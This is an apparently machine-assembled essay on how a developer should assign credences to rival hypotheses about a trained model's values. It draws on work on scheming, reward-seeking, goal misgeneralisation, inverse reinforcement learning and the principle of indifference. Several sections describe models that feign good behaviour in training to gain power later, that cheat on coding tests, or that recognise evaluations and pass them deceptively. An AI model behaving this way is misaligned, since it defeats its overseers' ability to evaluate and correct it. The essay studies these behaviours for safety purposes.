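# Assigning credences to hypotheses about an AI system's values when the evidence does not favour any of them

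## The problem and the concepts it needs

If a person has no more evidence for one of several hypotheses than for another, the principle of indifference requires them to believe each to the same degree. The principle matters for AI because developers infer a model's values mostly from its behaviour, and quite different values can produce the same behaviour in training and testing.

Suppose a developer has a finished model that has done its tasks well, followed its instructions and passed its safety tests. The developer can release it to everyone, release it in a limited form (for example, to a few customers, under monitoring and without access to sensitive systems), or withhold it. If the model's good conduct comes from the values its developers wanted it to have, full release is probably the best choice. If the conduct has some other source, it may not last. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral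 selection model*, an essay on how training shapes motives, argues that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes after release, depending on their motives. The developer has to choose anyway. Carlsmith (2021) remarks in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast, and a release is such a bet.

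### Four hypotheses about one model

The simplest hypothesis is that the model does what its developers intend. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, developers now mostly aim for a system that does as instructed in each context, whereas some older discussions pictured one that acts in its developer's long-term interest. The nearest category in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is the "training saint", which pursues whatever goal the training process rewards. A training saint differs from the intended model when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants. For example, a developer who wants true answers but rewards pleasing ones could end up with a training saint that aims to please.

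A second possibility is that the model is a reward-seeker. In reinforcement learning, a scoring process called the grader assigns a number, the reward, to the model's outputs, and training makes highly scored outputs more likely. A reward-seeker behaves well in training because reward is its final goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any model to the degree that it represents its grader and adapts to what it believes the grader rewards, whether as an end or as a means to something else. The broad definition suits the paper's experiment, but under it one model could fit two of the four hypotheses at once, and credence can be divided only among hypotheses that exclude each other. The narrow definition avoids this overlap.

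A schemer, by contrast, behaves well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue some other goal. Carlsmith compares it to an employee whose brain is wired to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make the employee better at engineering widgets. The employee cares only about composing music, but engineers widgets as well as possible so that the machine won't alter those musical values before the employee can get free. Some writers use "schemer" differently. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes systems that reason this way during training from systems that at some point take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers, whatever their earlier reasoning. Carlsmith's definition, which concerns reasoning during training, fits the developer's problem better because the developer wants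 to know why the model has behaved well so far.

Finally, the model may have a mixture of narrower motives, which *The behavioral selection model* calls a "kludge". A coding model might care about passing test cases, including faulty ones, and about pleasing the automated judge that scores its style, with each motive active only in some contexts. How such a model behaves after release depends heavily on which motives it has. Some mixtures would lead it to behave much as it did in training, and others could motivate it to try to gain power.

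A real model may not fit under a single heading. Carlsmith allows for models that combine these motives, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, which can vary with the kind of input. The developer could classify a mixed model by the motive that would determine its behaviour after release, but that is already a choice about how to divide the hypotheses.

### Credence, evidence and expected value

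A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents a person's confidence in a proposition. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, an essay in epistemology, uses 1 for virtual certainty. Carlsmith's report on scheming considers a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level AI model, trained by the standard methods of 2023 on varied long-horizon tasks. Carlsmith's credence is about 0.25 that such a model would perform well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. Carlsmith describes this number as a gut judgement, not the output of a quantitative model.

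A prior is the credence a person has before taking some piece of evidence into account. How far the evidence should move it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under another. With credences written as odds, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a developer's prior that a model is scheming is 0.25, which makes the odds 1 to 3. The model then behaves perfectly on a thousand routine tasks. Schemers and other models would both almost certainly do this, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the credence stays at 0.25. Another thousand such tasks would not change it. The developer then runs a harder test, which a schemer would pass 30% of the time and any other model 90% of the time. The model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds fall to 1 to 9 and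 the credence falls to 0.1.

The developer can use these credences to compare options by calculating the expected value of each. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the credence in that outcome and adding the products. The next table shows the calculation with invented values.

| Option | Value if not a schemer | Value if a schemer | Expected value at credence 0.1 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 |
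|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −50 | 4 | −5 | −20 |
| Limited release | 4 | −5 | 3.1 | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release has the highest expected value at a credence of 0.1 in scheming, limited release at 0.25, and withholding the model at 0.5. The best option changes at credences of about 0.12 and 0.44. The table is crude, in particular because it treats every model that is not a schemer as harmless, when a reward-seeker or a model with a bad mixture of motives may well do damage. But the best option would still depend on the credence in a more careful version. Where routine evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, that credence is just the prior, so the developer needs a reason for having one prior and not another.

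Some evidence does favour one hypothesis over another. Højmark and colleagues took a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, and made two copies. They trained each copy further on synthetic documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. If the model followed its developers' wishes, the second copy should have broken the promise more often, if the copies differed at all. The late checkpoint's result is therefore far more probable if it was following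 its grader's preferences than if it was following its developers' wishes. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the model is a reward-seeker or a schemer. The researchers say that their measure does not distinguish seeking reward as an end from seeking it as a means, because both look alike while oversight is present.

### The principle of indifference

Liu (forthcoming) states the principle precisely in *How to be indifferent*. A set of possibilities is evidentially symmetric for a person when that person's evidence supports none of them more than any other. The principle requires the person to spread credence uniformly over any such set. For the four hypotheses about the model, that would mean a credence of 0.25 in each.

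The rule is conditional, and whether it applies to a developer depends on how the condition is read. *Principles of Indifference* (Eva 2019) discusses a version in which rationality requires equal credences "in the absence of any relevant evidence". No developer meets that condition when deciding whether to release a system, because by then there are training records, test results and experience with earlier models. Liu's wording can still apply, since a large body of evidence may support several hypotheses equally. Liu's wording also leaves open whether having no evidence is enough to make possibilities symmetric, and a defender of the principle can deny that it is.

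The principle governs belief, not physical chance. Suppose someone has loaded a die heavily towards one face without revealing which. The physical chances of the six faces are unequal, but a person who knows only this has no more reason to expect a four than a two, so the principle assigns each face a credence of one sixth. Similarly, a credence of 0.25 in scheming would describe the developer's state of information about a model that already has its motives, whatever they are. It would not imply that a quarter of all training runs produce schemers.

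The rule rests on the idea that symmetry can dictate probability, which van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* traces from the seventeenth century on. The chapter begins with the mathematician Lagrange's remark that probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones, and that the only difficulty lies in enumerating the cases. That difficulty has turned out to be serious, because the credences the rule assigns can change with how one divides the possibilities or, as in van Fraassen's puzzle about a factory that makes cubes, with the quantity one measures.

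A precise answer gives each hypothesis a single credence, which can be used directly to calculate expected value. The principle is meant to supply that credence even when the evidence does not favour any hypothesis. Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that evidence often seems too poor to justify an exact number, so some philosophers give imprecise answers, representing a person's belief by a set of credence functions compatible with the evidence.

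### Why equal fit is not evidential symmetry

Even if the four hypotheses all predict the model's good record, the total evidence may still favour some of them over others. If a student hands in a perfect exam, the student may have known the material or stolen the answers. Either would make a perfect paper very probable, so the likelihood ratio for the paper is about 1. But if the questions were in a locked safe until that morning, the total evidence strongly favours the first explanation.

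Two hypotheses are evidentially symmetric when the total evidence favours neither. Their likelihoods are equal when one body of data, here the model's observed behaviour, is equally probable under both. Equal likelihoods leave the odds where background knowledge put them, so the total evidence may still favour one hypothesis. The total evidence can also be balanced when the likelihoods are unequal, for example if behaviour favours one hypothesis by three to one and background knowledge favours the other by three to one.

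For trained models, there is a good deal of relevant background knowledge. *The behavioral selection model* analyses motives by how strongly training reinforces them because of the behaviour they cause. In its basic model of training, reward-seekers, schemers and the best-adapted mixtures of motives all do equally well. Which of them training would produce then depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, meaning everything that affects the outcome apart from selection on behaviour. Schemers may be more likely because a great many long-term goals would each motivate scheming, but they may be less likely because reasoning from a distant goal to the usefulness of reward takes extra steps. The motives developers intend could have an advantage because training documents make them salient, but they are at a disadvantage if the grader sometimes rewards disobedience. The essay compares the combination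 of priors and selection to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence.

Other work also gives reasons to think the hypotheses are not equally likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates fitness-seekers as more likely than classic schemers and notes that recent misalignment has been trending towards fitness-seeking. Fitness-seekers include reward-seekers and systems that pursue other things closely tied to being selected in training. *Physics of RL* gives a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking becomes more likely as the reinforcement learning becomes more varied. If something like that holds in real training, a developer who knows how varied the training was has evidence about the AI's motives before looking at any of its outputs.

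These considerations support different hypotheses, and the strength of each is not reliably known. A developer who cannot tell which hypothesis they favour on balance cannot yet conclude that the evidence is symmetric. If two hypotheses were equally supported, any small extra reason for one should make it the better supported. Often it would not. A developer who learned that training had been slightly more varied than the records suggested would probably still be unable to say whether reward-seeking or scheming was better supported. The evidence in such cases seems incomparable rather than equal, and the principle as Liu states it requires equality.

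### The model's values and the user's values

So far the uncertainty has been about what a trained system values. It can also be about which reward function an assistant should attribute to its users. A reward function represents a goal by giving a number to each outcome or action. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from what the human does.

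In their example, a number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples, so each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, which gives the robot some evidence about θ. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. The expected worth of 90 paperclips is 90 times the robot's average estimate of θ, which exceeds 50 only when that average is above 5/9. If the robot had no evidence and spread its credence evenly over all values of θ, its average would be one half. It would then expect 45 from either 90 paperclips or 90 staples, so it would make 50 of each. With a different prior, it could choose 90 paperclips without having seen any evidence.

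Later work keeps this structure. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players know the robot's starting credences over candidate goals, and the robot updates them after every human action. Earlier studies of such games often used ten or fewer candidate goals, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10^400.

In this second version, someone has to build the prior into the machine. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, ask whose uncertainty a prior over reward functions should express. They argue that a prior that is only a component the designer builds into the agent is part of what is being evaluated, so it cannot also be the standard for evaluating the agent. They therefore let the prior represent the uncertainty of the designer, who decides whether to deploy the agent. On their account, designers can be uncertain even about their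 own preferences, because they have not yet taken the time to write them down exactly. A developer who gives an assistant equal credences over its users' goals thus still needs credences of their own about whether the resulting system is fit for release.

The evidence also differs between the two versions. The human in the office-supplies game gains when the robot learns the truth, and will even accept a smaller reward on one move to be more informative. A schemer's behaviour is most of the evidence its developer has, but the schemer gains when the developer does not learn the truth.

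## How observed behaviour can fail to separate value hypotheses

Two people who start with different credences should end up close together after seeing enough of the same evidence, but only if that evidence is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Many questions meet this condition, and this convergence is a common defence of arbitrary-looking priors.

For several pieces of evidence, each independent of the rest once a hypothesis is given, the odds rule becomes

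posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ,

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one piece. Suppose one developer begins with a credence of 0.5 that a model is scheming and another with 0.05, so their odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 19. The model passes ten tests, each with a likelihood ratio of one third. Both developers multiply their odds by about 1/59,000, both end with credences below 0.0001, and their disagreement no longer matters. If the likelihood ratio of each test is 1, as with the routine tasks described earlier, they stay at 0.5 and 0.05 however many tests they run.

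Even if the likelihood ratio is never exactly 1, more data of the same kind help only if the hypotheses still disagree about the next observation after taking account of the earlier ones. Small differences would add up if a schemer gave itself away at random on one routine task in a thousand. Its chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a slip would be about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record of that length would all but rule out scheming. But if one schemer in a thousand is careless and the others never slip, the likelihood ratio of a clean record never falls below 0.999, however long the record grows.

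### Reward functions that explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the basic version, an observer knows the environment, sees the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state) and assumes it is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why the reward function remains uncertain. First, a constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. Second, rescaling the rewards does not change the agent's behaviour, so an agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, two reward functions can differ in substance but have the same optimal policy in the observed environment.

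Reward functions that differ only by rescaling predict the same conduct everywhere, so confusing them does a developer no harm. Substantive differences are dangerous, but experiments can expose them. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely set the transition probabilities (the chances that each action leads to each state) can recover any non-constant reward function, up to rescaling, with only a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

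A simple case shows why so few choices are enough. Suppose the observer knows that an agent likes state A best and state B least, and sets the units so that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. State C is worth some unknown x. The observer offers the agent a choice between C for certain and an even gamble between A and B. The gamble is worth 0.5, so if the agent takes C, x is at least 0.5. The next gamble can then give A with a probability of 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining range. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices fix x to within a thousandth. This assumes that the agent always chooses what it likes best.

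Often the observer can't choose the environment, and several reward functions can then fit the data equally well even if the data are infinite (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with a partition of the set of reward functions. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same cell if f(R₁) = f(R₂).

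The likelihood ratio between any two members of a cell is exactly 1, so data can shift credence between cells but cannot change the relative credences within one. Suppose a cell contains two reward functions with prior credences of 0.02 and 0.01, and the data rule out every other cell. The posterior credences are then 2/3 and 1/3. The cell's total credence has risen from 0.03 to 1, but the odds between the two reward functions are still 2 to 1.

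The size of the cells depends on how the agent chooses. If it always acts optimally, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the agent ranks the others, and so can't predict what it would do if its favourite option disappeared. An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, so the observer can infer from the frequencies how much it values each action. Skalse and Abate prove that, for such an agent, all the reward functions in a cell rank all policies in the same order. The ambiguity is therefore harmless in the environment where the observer collected the data, but they find no such guarantee for new environments.

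Suppose an assistant can send a document through a faulty system, which delivers it to the right person half the time and to a stranger half the time. One reward function gives 10 if the right person gets it and 0 if the stranger does, and another gives the reverse. Sending is worth 5 under both. If not sending is worth 4 under both, an assistant with either reward function will send the document, and the same misdeliveries will follow. Then the system changes, and 90% of documents go to the stranger. Sending is now worth 1 under the first reward function and 9 under the second, so the first assistant mostly stops sending and the second sends more readily than before. Observing an assistant use the old system, for however long, could not have shown which reward function it had. The same problem can arise when a model is released, because release also changes its environment.

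### When the agent's competence is also unknown

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and errors. The pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity.

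The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations. Someone who keeps eating chocolate probably likes it, and it would be odd to suppose that they hate it and always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a fitting pair can also produce π with little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

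- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that always outputs π;
- a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that maximises immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises immediate reward.

A pair of planner p and reward function R that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, without proof. Their firmer result is that if (p, R) fits the observed behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The second pair is almost exactly as simple as the first, so a prior that favours simplicity gives a person's values and their reverse about the same credence.

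Program length depends on the programming language, and the intended pair could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. But designing that language would require already knowing which pair was intended. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

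This matters most for an assistant that has to serve a user, because mistaking R for −R would be disastrous. It matters less to a developer who only wants to predict a model, because both pairs imply the same policy, and a developer who knew the whole policy would have nothing left to predict. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* goes further and argues that goals are only summaries of behaviour, so there is no precise inner goal to discover. It uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are usually the only small black dots in its pond, so that it could be aiming at either flies or black dots. If the essay is right, some apparent uncertainty about values is empty, but this can only be true of hypotheses that agree about all behaviour. The two hypotheses about the frog could still disagree about whether it would snap at black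 pellets in a laboratory, and the developer's uncertainty is also about behaviour that hasn't been observed.

### Moving the coin

The best-known demonstration is several years old and used small game-playing networks, not language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour in every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

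A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels of this kind collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way, so a collected coin is weak evidence that the agent was after it. A missed coin is much better evidence. Suppose that an agent that was after the coin would miss it 5% of the time (an invented figure), while one that was only going right would miss it about 45% of the time. A collected coin then favours "get the coin" by only 1.7 to 1. One missed coin favours "go right" by about 9 to 1, and two by about 80 to 1, so a few altered levels can separate hypotheses that the 100,000 training levels could not.

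Instead of aiming to go right, the agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies for the coin, so no single value hypothesis fully described even this small network.

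Altering the training levels can also change which goal an agent acquires. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents were much better at pursuing it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

Such small numbers are encouraging, but somebody first has to notice which features coincide. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had coincided throughout training, so the agent's behaviour in training could not have shown which of the two it was following. A language model's training contains far more of these coincidences than a maze does, and most of them are harder to spot.

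### Inferring a language model's reward function

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They trained models to write less toxic text, with rewards from a toxicity classifier, and then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs so that they could check the result against a known answer. For each prompt, they paired a completion from the trained model, o⁺, with one from the original model, o⁻.

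Their method turns each completion o into a list of numbers φ(o), its features, which come from the model's own internal representations and stay fixed. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(o), so the task is to find the weights θ. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, so that no feature starts out as more important than another, although this depends on which features one starts with. The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

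P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))),

where α is a fixed number that sets how closely preferences follow rewards. Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues track the remaining uncertainty with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with one round and −897 with five, while accuracy at predicting the preferred completion hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). This model represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the log-determinant fell by about 0.34 per weight, which reduces the standard deviation of a typical weight by only about 16%. The later rounds still made a practical difference. A model trained on the reward inferred after round one avoided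 toxic words by producing broken fragments. Rewards from later rounds gave fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

However, a posterior can narrow without the data identifying the reward any better. Suppose the two completions in every pair differ by the same amount on one feature as on another. The data then constrain only the sum of the two features' weights, so an exact posterior would leave the difference between the weights as uncertain as it was in the prior. Bou and colleagues use an approximation that treats the weights as independent. It can't represent a known sum with an unknown difference, so it would make both weights look fairly certain. This could account for some of the measured contraction.

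Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward over fixed features is restrictive for complex behaviour. A more important limitation for the hypotheses in this report is that the reward depends only on the text of the completion. One model might avoid toxic text because it dislikes toxicity, and another because it expects a grader to penalise it. Both could produce the same pairs, and the method would then infer the same weights. Even if the posterior over the weights shrank to a single point, the odds between these motives would be unchanged.

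### Making rival motives predict different behaviour

One can separate those two models by changing what they believe about the grader. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the company's leaders wanted. They had first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but this didn't work. They had trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. After further training on documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users might copy the grader's supposed taste because it infers that users share it, so a shift towards the grader's preference would be likely on either hypothesis. If the model instead believes that the two parties want opposite things, the hypotheses predict different behaviour.

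Most of the experiments used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. The documents described what each party rewarded but never how a model behaved, so that the model could not imitate an example. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research. On one style choice, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the version without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its counterpart.

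During the o3 training run, the model became more likely to side with the grader, while its choices between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply more suggestible.

A positive result from this method is much more informative than a negative one. Models sometimes fail to recall the implanted beliefs during complex tasks, so a reward-seeker might show no shift. The method also assumes that the extra training changed nothing relevant except the model's beliefs, and it cannot distinguish reward-seekers from schemers while oversight lasts. Højmark and colleagues note that a model that seeks reward only as a means has no reason to continue once graders can no longer affect what it cares about. To test for this difference, researchers would have to convince the model that oversight had ended.

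### When the system can recognise a test

Moving the coin was enough to separate the hypotheses about the CoinRun agent because the agent could not tell that it was being tested. A schemer that recognises a test can behave as it did in training. In the earlier example, the prior credence in scheming was 0.25, and a schemer passed the test 30% of the time while any other model passed 90% of the time. If a schemer would recognise the test and also pass it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio returns to 1 and a pass leaves the credence at 0.25.

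| Chance that a schemer recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence in scheming after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reward-seekers can defeat a test in the same way. Højmark and colleagues reproduce an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. A reward-seeker that does this because it expects the test to reward loyalty to users will look like a model with the intended values. The researchers implanted beliefs through training, instead of stating them in the prompt, partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether this will keep working on more capable models.

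Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentions testing in evaluations and in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

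A model may recognise a test without acting on that recognition, and the evidence about how much recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two earlier studies with different results. In one, adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. The other found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it realises its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

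More realistic tests help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that, on three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in traditional evaluations. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. If two value hypotheses differ only in their predictions for those tasks, a developer's credences in them will stay close to the prior.

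## How equal credences depend on the way hypotheses are divided and measured

When tests cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about an AI system's values, a developer's credences in them come mostly from the prior. The principle of indifference is meant to supply that prior by giving each hypothesis equal credence, but the developer first has to decide which hypotheses to list. The developer can divide the same possibilities into hypotheses in many ways, and the principle gives different credences for different divisions.

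The standard example is the cube factory in van Fraassen's *Indifference*. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about it. A cube's edge is either between 0 and 1 cm or between 1 and 2 cm, and nothing favours either range, so the principle of indifference gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is at most 1 cm. But the area of each face is at most 4 cm², and dividing that into four equal ranges gives a probability of 1/4 that the area is at most 1 cm². Dividing the volume, which is at most 8 cm³, into eight equal ranges gives a probability of 1/8 that it is at most 1 cm³. These three conditions are equivalent, so the principle has assigned three different credences to one proposition. Bertrand posed a similar puzzle in the nineteenth century about a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral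 triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads credence evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, its endpoints or its midpoint.

Many writers have replied that such problems are badly posed because they do not specify which quantity is uniformly distributed. Van Fraassen answers that this reply gives up the principle, which was supposed to make up for missing information. Someone who already knew which quantity was uniformly distributed would not need it.

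### Dividing the hypotheses about a model

*Against Self-Location* (2024), a paper on the philosophy of probability, argues that even the outcomes on a finite list may not be the right ones to give equal credence. This contradicts the view, held by some, that the puzzle arises only for continuous quantities such as length. In *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2014) states the cube puzzle with only six propositions, two about length and four about area.

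The credence a developer gives to a model having the intended values depends on how the developer divides the hypotheses. A developer who asks only whether the model has the intended values, and finds nothing to favour either answer, gives the intended values a credence of 1/2. If the developer instead considers four hypotheses (intended values, reward-seeking, scheming and a mixture of narrower motives), that credence is 1/4. But schemers can have many different final goals. If the developer splits scheming into n hypotheses, one for each goal, the intended values get 1/(n + 3) and scheming gets n/(n + 3) in total.

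The next table applies several divisions of the hypotheses to the earlier release decision, in which full release was best if the credence in scheming was below about 0.12 and withholding was best if it was above about 0.44.

| Division | Credence in intended values | Credence in scheming | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or not | 1/2 | anything up to 1/2 | depends on the rest |
| Schemer or not | anything up to 1/2 | 1/2 | withhold |
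| Four hypotheses | 1/4 | 1/4 | limited release |
| Schemers split into 9 goals | 1/12 | 3/4 | withhold |
| Mixtures split into 6 kinds | 1/9 | 1/9 | full release |

Nothing about the model changes from row to row.

Every hypothesis on the list covers many possibilities, so "intended or not" can't be dismissed as lopsided just because there are many ways for a model to have unintended values. Intended values could mean doing as instructed in each context or acting in the developer's long-term interest. Ten narrow motives, each of which may be present or absent, make 1,013 different mixtures of two or more. The number of final goals a schemer could have depends on whether making paperclips counts as one goal or each size of paperclip counts separately. One could also keep scheming at 1/4 and divide that quarter equally among the possible final goals, but nothing in the principle determines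 the level at which to apply it.

It can take a lot of further evidence to make up for a bad division. With four hypotheses, the odds of scheming are 1 to 3. Splitting the scheming hypothesis into 81 hypotheses with different goals raises the odds to 81 to 3, or 27 to 1. A pass on the harder test from the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of one third, so the model would have to pass it four times, assuming the results are independent, to bring the odds back to 1 to 3.

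### Measuring how far ahead a system looks

Some differences between goals are matters of degree. In reinforcement learning, an agent with discount factor g values a reward t steps ahead gᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Its effective horizon is 1/(1 − g) steps. At g = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and a reward 50 steps ahead keeps about 0.5% of its value. At g = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and the same reward keeps about 61%. A system that hardly values the distant future has little reason to scheme by behaving well now for the sake of power much later.

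Suppose a developer knows only that g lies between 0 and 0.99, so the horizon lies between 1 and 100 steps. The horizon is more than 10 steps exactly when g is above 0.9. If credence is uniform over g, the probability of this is 0.09/0.99, or 1/11. If credence is uniform over the horizon, the probability is 90/99, or 10/11. If credence is uniform over the logarithm of the horizon, the range from 1 to 10 steps gets as much credence as the range from 10 to 100, so the probability is 1/2.

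The change-of-variables formula shows where the difference comes from. Let p(g) be the density of credence over g, meaning the credence per unit of g, and let q(h) be the density over the horizon h. A small range of g and the matching range of h must contain the same total credence, so

q(h) = p(g) × |dg/dh|.

Here g = 1 − 1/h, so dg/dh = 1/h². A uniform density of 1/0.99 over g therefore becomes a density of 1/(0.99h²) over the horizon, which is 10,000 times as high at 1 step as at 100 steps. Conversely, a uniform density over the horizon is concentrated near g = 0.99. Raising g from 0 to 0.01 lengthens the horizon by about a hundredth of a step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 50 steps to 100. Someone who thinks g is equally likely to fall in either of these intervals can't also treat equal intervals of the horizon as equally likely.

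| Quantity with uniform credence | Horizon above 10 steps | Horizon between 50 and 100 steps | Horizon above 10 steps, if the maximum is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Horizon | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Logarithm of horizon | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The last column shows that the answer can also depend on where the developer sets the upper limit. The evidence may not suggest any particular limit, but a uniform distribution over the horizon requires one.

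Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, points out that a change of coordinates preserves every probability if one transforms the distribution along with it. Someone who starts with a uniform credence over g therefore assigns a credence of 1/11 to a horizon above 10 steps, whether they calculate it using g or the horizon. This credence changes only if they replace that distribution with a uniform one over the horizon, which is a new assumption.

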